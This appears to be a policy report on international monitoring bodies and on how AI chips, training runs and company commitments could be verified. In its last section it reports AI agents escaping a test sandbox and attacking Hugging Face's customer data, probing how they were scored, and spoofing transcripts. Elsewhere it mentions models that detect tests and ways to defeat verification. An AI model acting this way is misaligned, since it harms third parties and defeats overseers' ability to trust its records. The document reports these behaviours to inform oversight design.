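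A fixed term is therefore not enough by itself to protect the head of a monitoring body. The treaty had no rules for dismissing a head, so the members were free to improvise. The American campaign would have been much harder if the treaty had allowed dismissal only for misconduct found by an independent inquiry, or if it had required the votes of two-thirds of all members.

In 2005 the United States opposed a third term for Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, who had contradicted it over Iraq. It gave up because other governments would not support it, so ElBaradei owed his job more to them than to any rule. In 2001 ExxonMobil had asked the White House whether the United States could have Robert Watson, the chair of the IPCC, replaced. Watson later lost his bid for a second term to a candidate the United States backed, three days before the vote on Bustani. Nobody broke any rules in replacing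 him. With a single, longer term, neither ElBaradei nor Watson would have had to please governments to stay on.

Seeking another job can make the head of a monitoring body look partial. Rafael Grossi ran for UN Secretary-General in 2026 while leading the IAEA. Al Jazeera's *Rafael Grossi is eyeing the UN's top job* (2026) reports that he came second in a Security Council straw poll in November, and that his plans for the UN seemed designed to suit President Trump. Any permanent member of the Council, including the United States, can veto a candidate. Iran already accuses Grossi of partisanship, and his candidacy makes that charge harder to answer even if all his reports on Iran are fair. Barring the heads of monitoring bodies from seeking another UN post until some time after they leave would help, though it might put off some good applicants.

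### Spying through the inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, a UN commission called UNSCOM searched for Iraq's missiles and its chemical and biological weapons, while the IAEA dealt with the nuclear programme. UNSCOM borrowed most of its staff from governments and relied on them for intelligence. Iraqi security units kept moving the evidence, so the inspectors began listening to the units' radios. Time describes how Scott Ritter, an American inspector, obtained scanners from Israeli intelligence, and how inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks. By the end of 1997 UNSCOM's leaders thought this was too dangerous, and American intelligence later provided an automatic listening device.

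UNSCOM's leaders knew about that operation, which served their search for weapons, but they did not know about a second one. The American technicians who installed the remote cameras UNSCOM used to watch Iraqi sites hid antennas in the equipment to intercept messages between Iraqi commanders and their units. The interception had nothing to do with UNSCOM's task, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. An American official told Gellman, who broke the story in the *Washington Post* in March 1999, that the agencies had been "very concerned about protecting our independence of access".

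The inspectors had already left Iraq before the revelations, in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed the country for four days. But Iraq had been calling them spies for years, and now it had proof. The Security Council replaced UNSCOM at the end of 1999, and Iraq admitted no weapons inspectors from the new commission until November 2002. Iraq might have kept them out that long even without the revelations, since it had obstructed UNSCOM from the beginning.

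The new commission, UNMOVIC, hired its inspectors as UN employees and paid for its work from Iraqi oil sales. Its leader, Hans Blix, a former head of the IAEA, insisted that governments could give intelligence to the inspectors but should receive none in return. UNMOVIC had no comparable scandal, and it was willing to contradict American claims. Another sensible precaution would be to let specialists from several countries take apart any monitoring equipment before one country's technicians install it.

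The one-way rule may lead governments to pass on less information, because they get nothing in return. The rule is also no proof to a suspicious country that nothing leaks. Iran has other reasons for keeping inspectors out, but the history of UNSCOM makes its worries about confidentiality harder to dismiss.

### Late payments to the IAEA and the OPCW

The IAEA and the OPCW get most of their money from assessed contributions, which are compulsory shares of the budget based largely on the size of each member's economy. The IAEA's members must pay at the start of the year or within 30 days of getting the bill, whichever is later, but many miss the deadline. The United States and China together owe about 45% of the IAEA's annual budget, or roughly $250 million, and both have increasingly paid late, according to *Funding Crisis Leaves UN Nuclear Watchdog Begging for Resources*, by John Carlson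 and John Tilemann in The Korea Times.

In June 2026 Grossi told the IAEA's Board that the agency had enough money to operate only until mid-August. The EU (2026) complained at the meeting that more than half of the members had not yet paid their contributions. The agency kept operating, and its inspectors were at Bushehr in September. It had survived a similar cash shortage in 2023. World Nuclear News' *IAEA to run out of money within weeks, Grossi warns* reports that members then owed more than €200 million and that Grossi did not know whether he could pay salaries the following month.

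The IAEA's penalty for not paying is mild. A member loses its vote only once it is more than two years behind, so a government can pay a year late every year and still vote. Carlson and Tilemann think the penalty has been enough to prevent long defaults, but they note that uncertainty about payments forces the agency to postpone or drop work. The IAEA has proposed a larger reserve fund, which would help with late payments but not with a member that stopped paying altogether.

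Deutsch (2026) reports in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* that the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) was missing about €21 million in November, a quarter of its €83 million budget, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Its new head, Sabrina Dallafior, said it would pause operations in December to take stock. The OPCW may have to suspend the destruction of banned munitions in Syria, just when a Syrian government is finally helping to find them.

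A monitoring body can apparently lose funding even when its largest contributor approves of its work. The United States reportedly limited funding to two WMD verification agencies, although the State Department had described both as directly advancing American national security (Stricker, 2026, *Washington Reportedly Limits Funding to Key WMD Verification Agencies*). The limits therefore don't look like retaliation for a finding.

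Capping each member's share of the budget would limit the damage any one government could do by withholding its payment. If no member paid more than 10% of the OPCW's budget, a single default would leave a gap of at most about €8 million a year. But other countries would have to pay more, and many would object. Another solution is to charge users. The World Intellectual Property Organization, a UN agency, gets more than nine-tenths of its income from fees for registering patents and trademarks, so it hardly depends on governments' contributions. The closest equivalent for inspectors was UNMOVIC's share of Iraqi oil revenue, but few countries that had not lost a war would agree to pay for their own inspection this way.

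A monitoring body funded from the UN's own budget would not be much safer. Under current rules, the UN must credit unspent money to its members, even when the money went unspent only because they had not paid it. According to the UN, a senior official warned the General Assembly that the organization might have to give back about $1.3 billion in 2027 that it had never collected.

### The American withdrawals and the IPCC's budget

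On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to leave 66 international bodies, 31 of them connected with the UN. *Withdrawing the United States From International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (Federal Register, 2026) lists them all. They include the IPCC, its counterpart for biodiversity, the UN climate convention, and the UN register in which governments report their arms exports and imports, but not the IAEA or the OPCW.

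Much of the withdrawal had happened before the order. The United States had already stopped funding the climate convention and had failed to report its emissions in 2025. The convention gets about 22% of its core budget from the United States, and the businessman Michael Bloomberg and other donors promised to cover the gap, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the withdrawals. Leaving the convention takes a year from written notice. A government cannot formally leave the IPCC, but it can stop attending, nominating authors and paying. The United States did all three in 2025. Fifty-five authors from American institutions are still working on the next assessment, and charities are helping to pay for their travel.

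The money matters more to the IPCC because all its contributions are voluntary. The United States has provided about 30% of them over the panel's history but gave nothing in 2025. The IPCC (2026) reports that the panel spent 6.9 million Swiss francs that year and received 3.8 million, which reduced its cash from 17.8 million to 14.7 million. The remaining cash would cover the same annual shortfall for nearly five years, or the same spending for about two if contributions stopped. PINA (2026) reported that by June 2026 the panel had received only 19% of its approved budget for the year.

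The more immediate danger came from the consensus rule, since the IPCC can't spend its savings without a budget that every government accepts. In March 2026 Saudi Arabia insisted on discussing the disputed timetable for the next assessment and warned that postponing the discussion might leave the budget unapproved, Carbon Brief reported. Governments met in Addis Ababa in October but agreed on neither the timetable nor the budget. They approved a 2027 budget only at an extra online session in December, and postponed the timetable again, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). That budget is only partial, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the session.

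If the EU's institutions can't agree on a budget, the EU may spend up to a twelfth of the previous year's budget each month until they do. With a similar rule, the IPCC could have carried on working while governments argued about the timetable.

Voluntary funding can be as reliable as compulsory funding when a body's budget is small. When the first Trump administration cut its payments to the IPCC in 2017, other countries gave more. They could afford to because the panel costs only about $9 million a year, according to Inside Climate News' *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*. A few governments could rescue a scientific panel on AI in the same way, but they would find it much harder to replace the $250 million that the IAEA needs from the United States and China.

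### What independence costs

A body that governments can't easily close or defund is also harder for them to correct. Some of the complaints about the investigation in Syria concerned real weaknesses. According to UN records, a rival draft resolution in November 2017 expressed regret that the investigators had not visited the sites of attacks and lacked a full chain of custody for their evidence. One of those sites, Khan Shaykhun, was in a war zone, which was a good reason to stay away, but Council members were entitled to ask about it. A renewal vote gives them a chance to demand better methods, although in the Security Council one country can use that vote to end the work.

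Members could keep the useful part of periodic renewal by reviewing the body every few years, with its mandate continuing unless two-thirds of them voted to end it. The head could have a secure term and answer to outside auditors, who would be better placed than diplomats to judge whether the organisation was well run. Both arrangements would give governments less control than they have now, and some would refuse to join because of that.

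A monitoring body that replaces government money becomes dependent on other funders. The IAEA already relies on voluntary payments for work that its regular budget doesn't cover, and Carlson and Tilemann warn that this can give donors too much influence over its priorities. Foundations that support climate scientists aren't accountable to voters. Fees from AI companies would give an AI body steadier income, but the UN's AI panel has already had to defend having company employees among its members. A body whose salaries depended on those companies would face much harder questions about its independence. Governments would at least have to make the fees compulsory and set the rate, so that no company could threaten to stop paying after an unfavorable report.

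## What inspectors could check in AI

Even with a secure mandate and steady funding, an AI monitoring body would need something to inspect. The IAEA has nuclear material to count, and the closest equivalent in AI is the specialised chips that developers use to train and run models. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers the alternatives and finds them worse, because electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up very little space.

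But enriched uranium shows what someone has done to it, while a chip looks the same whether it has trained a forbidden model or forecast the weather. Inspectors would have to find out where the chips are and, separately, what they have been doing. Baker and colleagues divide this into four checks on large-scale computing, which they define as the use of thousands of high-end chips for several months:

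- The developer really did the work it declared.
- The declared models, data and code obey the rules.
- Known data centres did no other large jobs.
- Nobody has a large hidden data centre, or many small ones working together.

A cheater only has to get past one of these checks, so the system is about as reliable as the weakest one. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four checks.

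| Layer | What it observes | How a cheat might defeat it | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features inside chips | Signed records of each job | Hack the chip, or plant a flaw at the factory | Needs years of research |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | Disguise or encrypt the data | Needs research; the best versions also need new hardware |
| Sensors and re-running of jobs | Power use, and whether declared results are reproducible | Exaggerate how much computing a declared job needed | Needs research |
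| Whistleblower programmes | What employees choose to report | Use a small, loyal team | Could start soon |
| Interviews | Inconsistencies in what employees say | Rehearse the answers | Could start soon |
| National intelligence | Messages, computer systems and human sources | Keep better secrets | Already exists |

Ansari (2026) rated 20 hardware methods in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* and came to a similar view. Inspectors can already visit sites and meter their electricity, but the methods a treaty would need most are the least developed.

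### Sales and location records

The United States already has to track chips around the world to enforce its export controls. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) assess methods the country could introduce within about a year, and think these methods could also help monitor an international agreement.

The simplest method is to pick some chips at random and trace them through invoices, shipping documents and warehouse records. Avellar and Grunewald rate this as not very effective because smugglers can forge documents and many chips pass through small resellers.

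They rate visits much higher, but inspectors can be fooled too. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the smugglers had already shipped the real servers and set out replicas with copied labels and serial-number stickers for the inspectors. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Inspectors therefore need to test that the machines work.

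An inspector could also name a chip by its serial number and give the owner a day or two to deliver it to a nearby office. This would be little trouble for most owners. Technicians at one American computing centre with 1,056 such chips, for example, were already replacing about 0.45% of them a year because of faults.

Inspectors could check a chip's location remotely by timing signals. A server in a known place sends the chip a message that only that chip can answer, and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply after two milliseconds means that the chip is at most 300 km away. Avellar and Grunewald cite an estimate that the servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A cheat might take over one of the servers, or use an unusually fast private line to make a chip seem closer than the system would normally estimate.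 The method also can't find a chip sitting in a warehouse.

In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill to require location checks on exported AI chips. Such rules would work best for new chips. For the millions already in use, inspectors would first have to find out who owns them and where they are.

### Power use and satellite images

Outsiders can already estimate the computing capacity of some large data centres. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

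Finding an unknown site is harder. Satellites can detect construction and waste heat, but a government could put a data centre underground, under water or inside what looks like an ordinary factory. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement to their six layers. They point out that hiding a site is also risky, because few companies know how to build an underwater data centre and their employees might talk.

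An electricity meter can help reveal undeclared chips at a known site. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests comparing the power that the declared chips should use with the site's actual use. If an operator declared 10,000 chips that each needed a kilowatt, including cooling, inspectors would expect a reading of about 10 megawatts and would need an explanation if the meter showed 15.

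Power readings do not show what the chips are doing, because a climate simulation can use as much power as training a model. Ansari found no published estimate of how often power readings alone would raise false alarms. Software that also analyzes network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95% accuracy, but only when nobody was trying to disguise it.

### Chips that report on themselves

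A chip feature called secure boot allows only approved system software to run, and that software could sign a record of every job the chip runs. Another feature, confidential computing, could let inspectors test a developer's model without seeing the model, and without the developer seeing the test. Versions of both features already exist because cloud customers want to protect their data.

The security features and counters on existing chips are probably not secure enough to use against a government that owns the chips. Baker and colleagues mention a graduate student who broke one of Intel's security features with a laptop. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but engineers designed the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them the easiest option for a cheat to defeat. Ansari cites estimates that secure meters would take five and a half to eight years to develop and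 deploy. Replacing insecure chips would also be expensive, since 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Network taps and power sensors avoid some of this expense because technicians can add them to existing machines. But inspectors might need millions of them. Both sides would also have to be sure that the readings were accurate and that nobody had hidden spying equipment inside the devices, as American technicians did with UNSCOM's cameras.

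Ansari argues that chips do not have to be tamper-proof for inspection to work, as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find later. A government laboratory might be able to open and alter a few chips, but would struggle to do this to thousands. A flaw planted at the factory would be a worse problem, because every chip would have it and none would look unusual.

### How many chips to check

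Suppose someone has tampered with 5% of the chips in a data centre. Each chip that an inspector picks at random has a 95% chance of being sound, so the chance that 59 are all sound is 0.95⁵⁹, or about 5%. An inspector who checks 59 chips will therefore find at least one that has been tampered with about 95% of the time, whether the centre has 10,000 chips or a million.

The calculation assumes that inspectors choose from a complete list of the chips, that nobody swaps any before the check, and that the test always detects tampering. If the test detected tampering only half the time, 59 checks would have about a 78% chance of finding a tampered chip, and inspectors would need 119 checks to reach 95%. If the test wrongly flagged 1% of sound chips, an honest centre would have about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in 59 checks.

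The size of the centre matters if cheating requires a fixed number of chips. Five thousand chips are 5% of a centre with 100,000, but only 0.5% of a centre with a million. Inspectors at the larger centre would have to check 598 chips to have the same chance of finding one of the five thousand. That is still manageable, so the number of checks is less of an obstacle than the lack of a complete list and a reliable test.

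### Sampling the training records

Inspectors could also sample the records of a training run. A developer can regularly save a copy of the model's parameters during training and record which data it used between saves. Inspectors would choose some of these intervals at random, repeat the training on computers that both sides trust, and check whether they got roughly the same result. The developer could guard the building and control what information left it, while the inspectors ran and guarded the computers.

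Repeating a developer's declared work should expose a crude lie, such as leaving forbidden data out of the records. But a developer might be able to fake a convincing history, and researchers do not yet have a complete set of tests to prevent that. This method also cannot detect a job that the developer never declared.

To find missing jobs, inspectors would need to account for all the computing in a data centre. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job and that auditors check how much computing goes into making models more capable. In their example, a slowdown reduces that share from 66% to 20%. They think the basic version is too easy to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. An error of six percentage points would not hide a cut that large, but it might hide a secret project, since 6% of a large company's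 chips could train a fairly capable model.

### Testing finished models

Tests of finished models come closest to measuring what people worry about. If a model breaks into a practice network, that is good evidence that it can do so, but a failed attempt is much weaker evidence that it can't. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a simulated cyberattack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it until testers let the model process at least 30 million tokens, or small pieces of text. An inspector who set a lower limit would have underestimated some of these models.

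Recent models can also detect tests and change their behaviour during them. Rost notes that full access to a model's parameters and training records does not solve this. A developer could cheat more simply by giving inspectors a weaker model than the one it uses itself. Inspectors who test only public products would also miss models that a company or an army keeps for its own use.

### Whistleblowers

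Many people work on a large AI project, and inspectors could learn from them. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. In the programme they describe, employees could see some of what their employer had told the inspectors. Employees would also meet inspectors regularly in person, which would make it harder for anyone to silence the employees. They could report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward.

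Such a programme needs no new technology and could reveal things that sensors can't detect, such as an undeclared discovery. It would also make technical cheating riskier, because tampering with thousands of chips requires engineers, who might disclose it. A source inside Iraq similarly helped inspectors find documents.

A government could give secret AI work to a few trusted people and watch them closely. A Chinese or American engineer might face years in prison for telling foreigners about a military project. Secret projects may also need fewer people in future. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, developers increasingly use AI systems to build the next version of those systems.

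### Counting chips and judging capability

The main objection to relying on chips is that inspectors can't determine what a model can do by counting them. Better methods let developers train a more capable model on the same chips every year.

Anthropic's recent figures strengthen this objection. On 4 December 2026 its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) adds that Anthropic now recommends a regulatory threshold of 10²⁵. That would cover more of its models, whereas Belfield's suggested limit for an international agency, 10²⁶, would have missed most of those released in 2026.

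To estimate roughly how much room a lower threshold leaves, we can assume that a chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about what an H100 achieves in training, and that training lasts 90 days.

| Operations needed for training | H100 chips needed for 90 days |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | About 32,000 |
| 10²⁵ | About 3,200 |
| 10²⁴ | About 320 |

A training run of 10²⁵ operations still takes thousands of chips, so it is large enough for the methods Baker and colleagues describe. If developers became ten times more efficient again, they could train a similar model on a few hundred chips, and inspectors would have to check many more, much smaller sites. Newer chips, which do more operations a second, have the same effect.

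*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called Anthropic's figures really bad news for agreements that rely on monitoring computing. One reply pointed out that the figures cover most of the year's Claude models but may not include the largest. Other developers have certainly used more computing. Our World in Data reports an estimate of about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, the highest for any model, but about half of the notable models in the same database have no figure.

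The first model to reach a new level of ability often needs a huge amount of computing, but later models can match it with much less. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit on computing will work indefinitely. They think verification should show governments what the newest models can do, so that governments can prepare defences before those abilities spread. This is a more realistic aim than preventing anyone from acquiring a dangerous ability.

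Developers can also get around a limit on computing without any new discovery. When the EU drafted its AI Act, the initial stage of training used 90% to 99% of the computing, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Much of the improvement now comes from later training and from distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's answers. A developer could train a large model in secret and release only the small one, or divide training among many cloud companies. Ansari cites a calculation that an older model, BLOOM, could have been trained in 58 parts, each too small to attract attention.

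A limit could instead apply to the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested using pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes the idea but notes that the measure leaves out later training, which teaches models to write code and solve science problems. An AI agency would probably need several such measures and would have to change them often.

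An inspection agency would need some staff with nearly the same skills as the developers. Technicians can count chips and read meters, but to judge whether a declared job needed a month of computing, an inspector has to know how quickly the best engineers could have done it, and companies keep their best methods secret. Inspectors had a similar problem in Iraq, where they needed a Manhattan Project veteran to recognise the enrichment plant in photographs they had taken. Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators about as much access as its internal risk teams have, which might train some of the people an agency would need.

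### Open-weight models

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, inspectors cannot get them back. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that in October 2026 the best open-weight model was six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. If that gap holds, governments would have about half a year from when a dangerous hacking ability first appears to when anyone can download a model that has it.

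People can also modify these models cheaply. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers weakened a model's safety training with ten examples, for less than $0.20. They did this both through a company's paid service and with open-weight models, so keeping the parameters secret does not prevent it. Inspectors watching large data centres would not notice such a small job.

Monitoring would still reveal some of what happens after a model is released. A fraud or hacking operation that ran millions of copies of a model would need a lot of chips, so inspectors might notice it. They would have to look beyond the leading developers, because Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that those companies together probably use less than half of the world's AI computing.

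A rule on open-weight models has to apply before release, because a promise to withdraw a model later would offer very little protection. Inspectors could check whether the developer had let outsiders test the model before releasing it.

### Which commitments are verifiable now

| Commitment | How inspectors would check | Verifiable now? |
|---|---|---|
| Switch off a data centre | Visits and power meters | Yes |
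| Keep declared chips at a declared site | Random checks of working chips | Mostly, if there is a complete list |
| Build no new giant data centres | Satellite images, power use, suppliers' records | Mostly, though disguised sites could escape |
| Let outsiders test a model before release | The outsiders run the tests | Yes, but the tests may miss dangers |
| Keep each training run below a computing limit | Chip records, sensors, repeated training | Only if the developer cooperates |
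| Train no model with a particular dangerous ability | Tests and whistleblowers | No |
| Stop research on more efficient methods | Whistleblowers and intelligence | No |

The commitments that inspectors can check most reliably tend to be expensive. A company that switches off a data centre loses all the income from it, including from harmless uses. Despite this cost, the draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to turn off their chips if inspectors could not establish that the chips were doing only permitted work. Inspectors would then keep checking that the chips stayed off.

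Few governments would agree to that unless they thought the danger was extreme. A limit on training would let companies keep serving their customers, but it depends on methods that may not be ready until the 2030s. Governments could start with a register of new chips and routine visits to the largest data centres, which would be useful under almost any later agreement. They could also pay for research on secure chips and sensors now, since waiting for a treaty would delay its inspections by several years.

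## Can an international body hold AI companies to their commitments?

Even if an AI company makes a promise that inspectors could check, it may refuse to let them in. Treaties generally bind governments, not companies, so foreign inspectors can enter a private data centre only if national law obliges the owner to admit them. Governments have solved this problem for chemical companies but failed to solve it for drug companies.

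### Inspections of chemical companies

Every member of the chemical weapons treaty has to write the treaty's bans into its criminal law and set up an office to deal with the OPCW. Companies that make or use more than a set quantity of certain chemicals report to this office, which passes the figures on to the OPCW. National officials escort the OPCW's inspectors. If an American company refuses entry, the government can ask a judge for a warrant.

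The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals on three schedules, roughly in order of how directly someone could use them as weapons. It also covers thousands of ordinary plants that make other organic chemicals, because a government might convert them to make weapons. In the late 2010s the OPCW, which implements the treaty, planned 241 industry inspections a year. Eleven were at the few sites allowed to handle Schedule 1 chemicals, such as nerve agents, and the other 230 were at other industrial sites.

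| Chemicals at the site | Inspections a year | Minimum notice | Longest visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2 (limited commercial use) | 42 | 48 hours | 96 hours |
| Schedule 3 (large-scale commercial use) | 19 | 120 hours | 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | 169 | 120 hours | 24 hours |

The OPCW chooses Schedule 2 sites mainly by risk. It chooses Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production sites at random, with some weighting to spread inspections between countries. It can inspect a site in these two groups at most twice a year. Each country also has a combined annual limit for the two groups of three inspections plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 such sites can therefore get at most 8 inspections a year, or one for every 12 or 13 sites, while a country with 1,000 can get at most 20, or one for every 50.

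More than 4,000 ordinary plants are open to inspection, so inspectors would visit the average plant about once every 25 years. A company that cheated for a year or two would probably not be caught. An AI agency could inspect each company far more often because there are so few frontier developers, unless the United States and China negotiated a similar cap on inspections for countries with large industries.

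The Chemical Weapons Convention protects trade secrets fairly well. Inspectors can usually find out whether a plant is making weapons without learning its recipes. They analyse samples on site where possible, and their software can check a sample against a library of banned and restricted chemicals without revealing what else the sample contains. Companies can also ask inspectors to leave sensitive documents at the plant. American law goes further than the treaty. It forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country and lets the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security. If an American AI law let the president refuse inspections in the same way, it would give China little assurance that American companies were keeping their commitments.

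Chemical companies helped design these rules and tested them in practice inspections. They also had a commercial reason to support the treaty, which restricts trade in some chemicals with countries that stay out. The American industry's trade association estimated that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join.

### Why biological weapons have no inspectors

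The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspection system. In 1995 governments began negotiating a protocol to add one, with declarations, visits to randomly chosen sites and investigations of suspected breaches. PhRMA, which represents American drug companies, opposed routine visits. A company may spend years developing a strain of microbe that makes a valuable drug, and a competitor that obtained a few cells could grow its own supply. Russian experts had toured two Pfizer sites in 1994 under a separate agreement, and the experience reportedly hardened the industry's opposition.

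Negotiators weakened the random visits to address the companies' fears, letting the host decide how much to show. The United States still rejected the draft in July 2001. Like the companies, it worried about commercial secrets, but it also argued that the protocol would endanger American research on defending against biological attack and would not catch cheats. The doubt about catching cheats was serious, because the equipment that makes vaccines can also grow anthrax.

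Inspectors can count an AI company's chips and meter its electricity without learning much about its methods, as they can when checking a chemical plant. But a finished model is more like a microbe, because anyone who leaves with a copy has the product. Developers will probably resist giving inspectors access to the model itself unless the inspectors can test it without being able to copy it.

Drug companies also had little to gain from the protocol, whereas chemical companies stood to lose exports. Belfield suggests that governments could give AI developers a similar incentive by stopping them from accumulating large numbers of advanced chips unless they accepted oversight.

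### Promises to the White House

AI companies have so far made most of their safety promises voluntarily. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies accepted eight commitments drawn up with the White House, which included testing their models for dangers, protecting the models' parameters from theft and reporting what the models could do. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) assesses how well the companies kept these commitments.

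The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators. A company got a point for each indicator that its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had met. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on about three-quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed up only in July 2024. Companies did worst on protecting their models' parameters, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had arranged to share non-public information with the government. Every company reported what its models could do, which also helps to promote them.

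A company with a low score may still have kept its commitments, because most of them did not require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures private. Some high scores are too generous. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, but several of them made no models that produce either.

The study also cannot establish whether the promises changed anything. The first seven companies to sign averaged 69% and the next eight 45%. Wang and colleagues think the first group scored higher because its business practices already fitted the commitments better, which is the selection effect again. The White House had not set up any monitoring, so nobody had recorded what the companies were doing before they signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment,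 including what they changed because of it.

### Whether scores rise after publication

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run mainly from Stanford University, gives some evidence that public scoring can get companies to disclose more. It scores developers on 100 indicators, such as what they publish about training data and risks. The average score was 37 in the first edition, according to Fortune (2023), and 58 in the second, in 2024. Much of the rise came directly from the scoring, because the Index's researchers asked developers to submit reports for the second edition, and the developers disclosed new information on an average of about 17 indicators.

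*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the average score had fallen to 40. This was partly because the researchers had added indicators, made others stricter and included companies such as DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. But Stanford HAI also reports large falls at individual companies, including Meta, whose score went from 60 to 31. It concludes that transparency depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

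The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group concerned with the dangers of AI, grades companies on safety more broadly. In its first index, in 2024, Anthropic came top with a C and Meta failed. In July 2026 Anthropic was still top, with a C+, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The Future of Life Institute (2026) reports that Meta had risen from sixth to fourth since the previous edition and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh.

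Meta might have improved partly because of its earlier bad grades, but xAI had the same reason to improve and got worse. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous. So far, bad publicity seems to have had some effect on what companies publish, but little on whether they will promise to pause.

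The closest thing to an international reporting system for AI companies is the G7's Hiroshima process. In 2023 the G7 governments agreed on a code of conduct with 11 commitments for developers, and since February 2025 the OECD has collected and published companies' accounts of how they apply it. By September 2025, twenty organisations had reported, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and several Japanese companies. They all answer the same questions, which makes comparison easier. But participation is voluntary, and the OECD neither verifies nor scores the answers, so there is no measure of whether the companies have improved.

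### Who could investigate the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models, for roughly two and a half days. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated test environment. Hugging Face said they had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

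Hugging Face itself stopped the attack and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI had connected the attack to its own test. OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. An article in Fortune (2026) argued that if the companies had kept quiet about this and similar incidents, no independent institution would have discovered them. That is slightly too strong for this case, since Hugging Face had already announced the attack. But outsiders might never have learned whose agents were responsible, and an incident that stayed inside one company's computers would have had no outside victim to report it.

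California law did not require OpenAI to report the attack either. It requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but only if the incidents kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*.

OpenAI investigated with the help of outside advisers and published a technical report on 26 August. It also let in METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

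OpenAI first said that the agents were looking for the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* also reports that 7% of the transcripts METR examined were spoofed. Future inspectors therefore can't assume that even an honest developer's records accurately describe what its agents did.

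But METR investigated at OpenAI's invitation. Its investigation did not cover OpenAI's own inquiry or planned fixes, and OpenAI could redact the report. According to The Decoder, METR has since called for independent investigators to examine whether training caused such behaviour and whether a developer's remedies would work, a process that could take weeks or months.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had no power to demand evidence. In its September brief, the panel found that basic cybersecurity practices had been overlooked and that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. A UN panel can explain to governments why an incident matters to them, but it depends on others to establish the facts.

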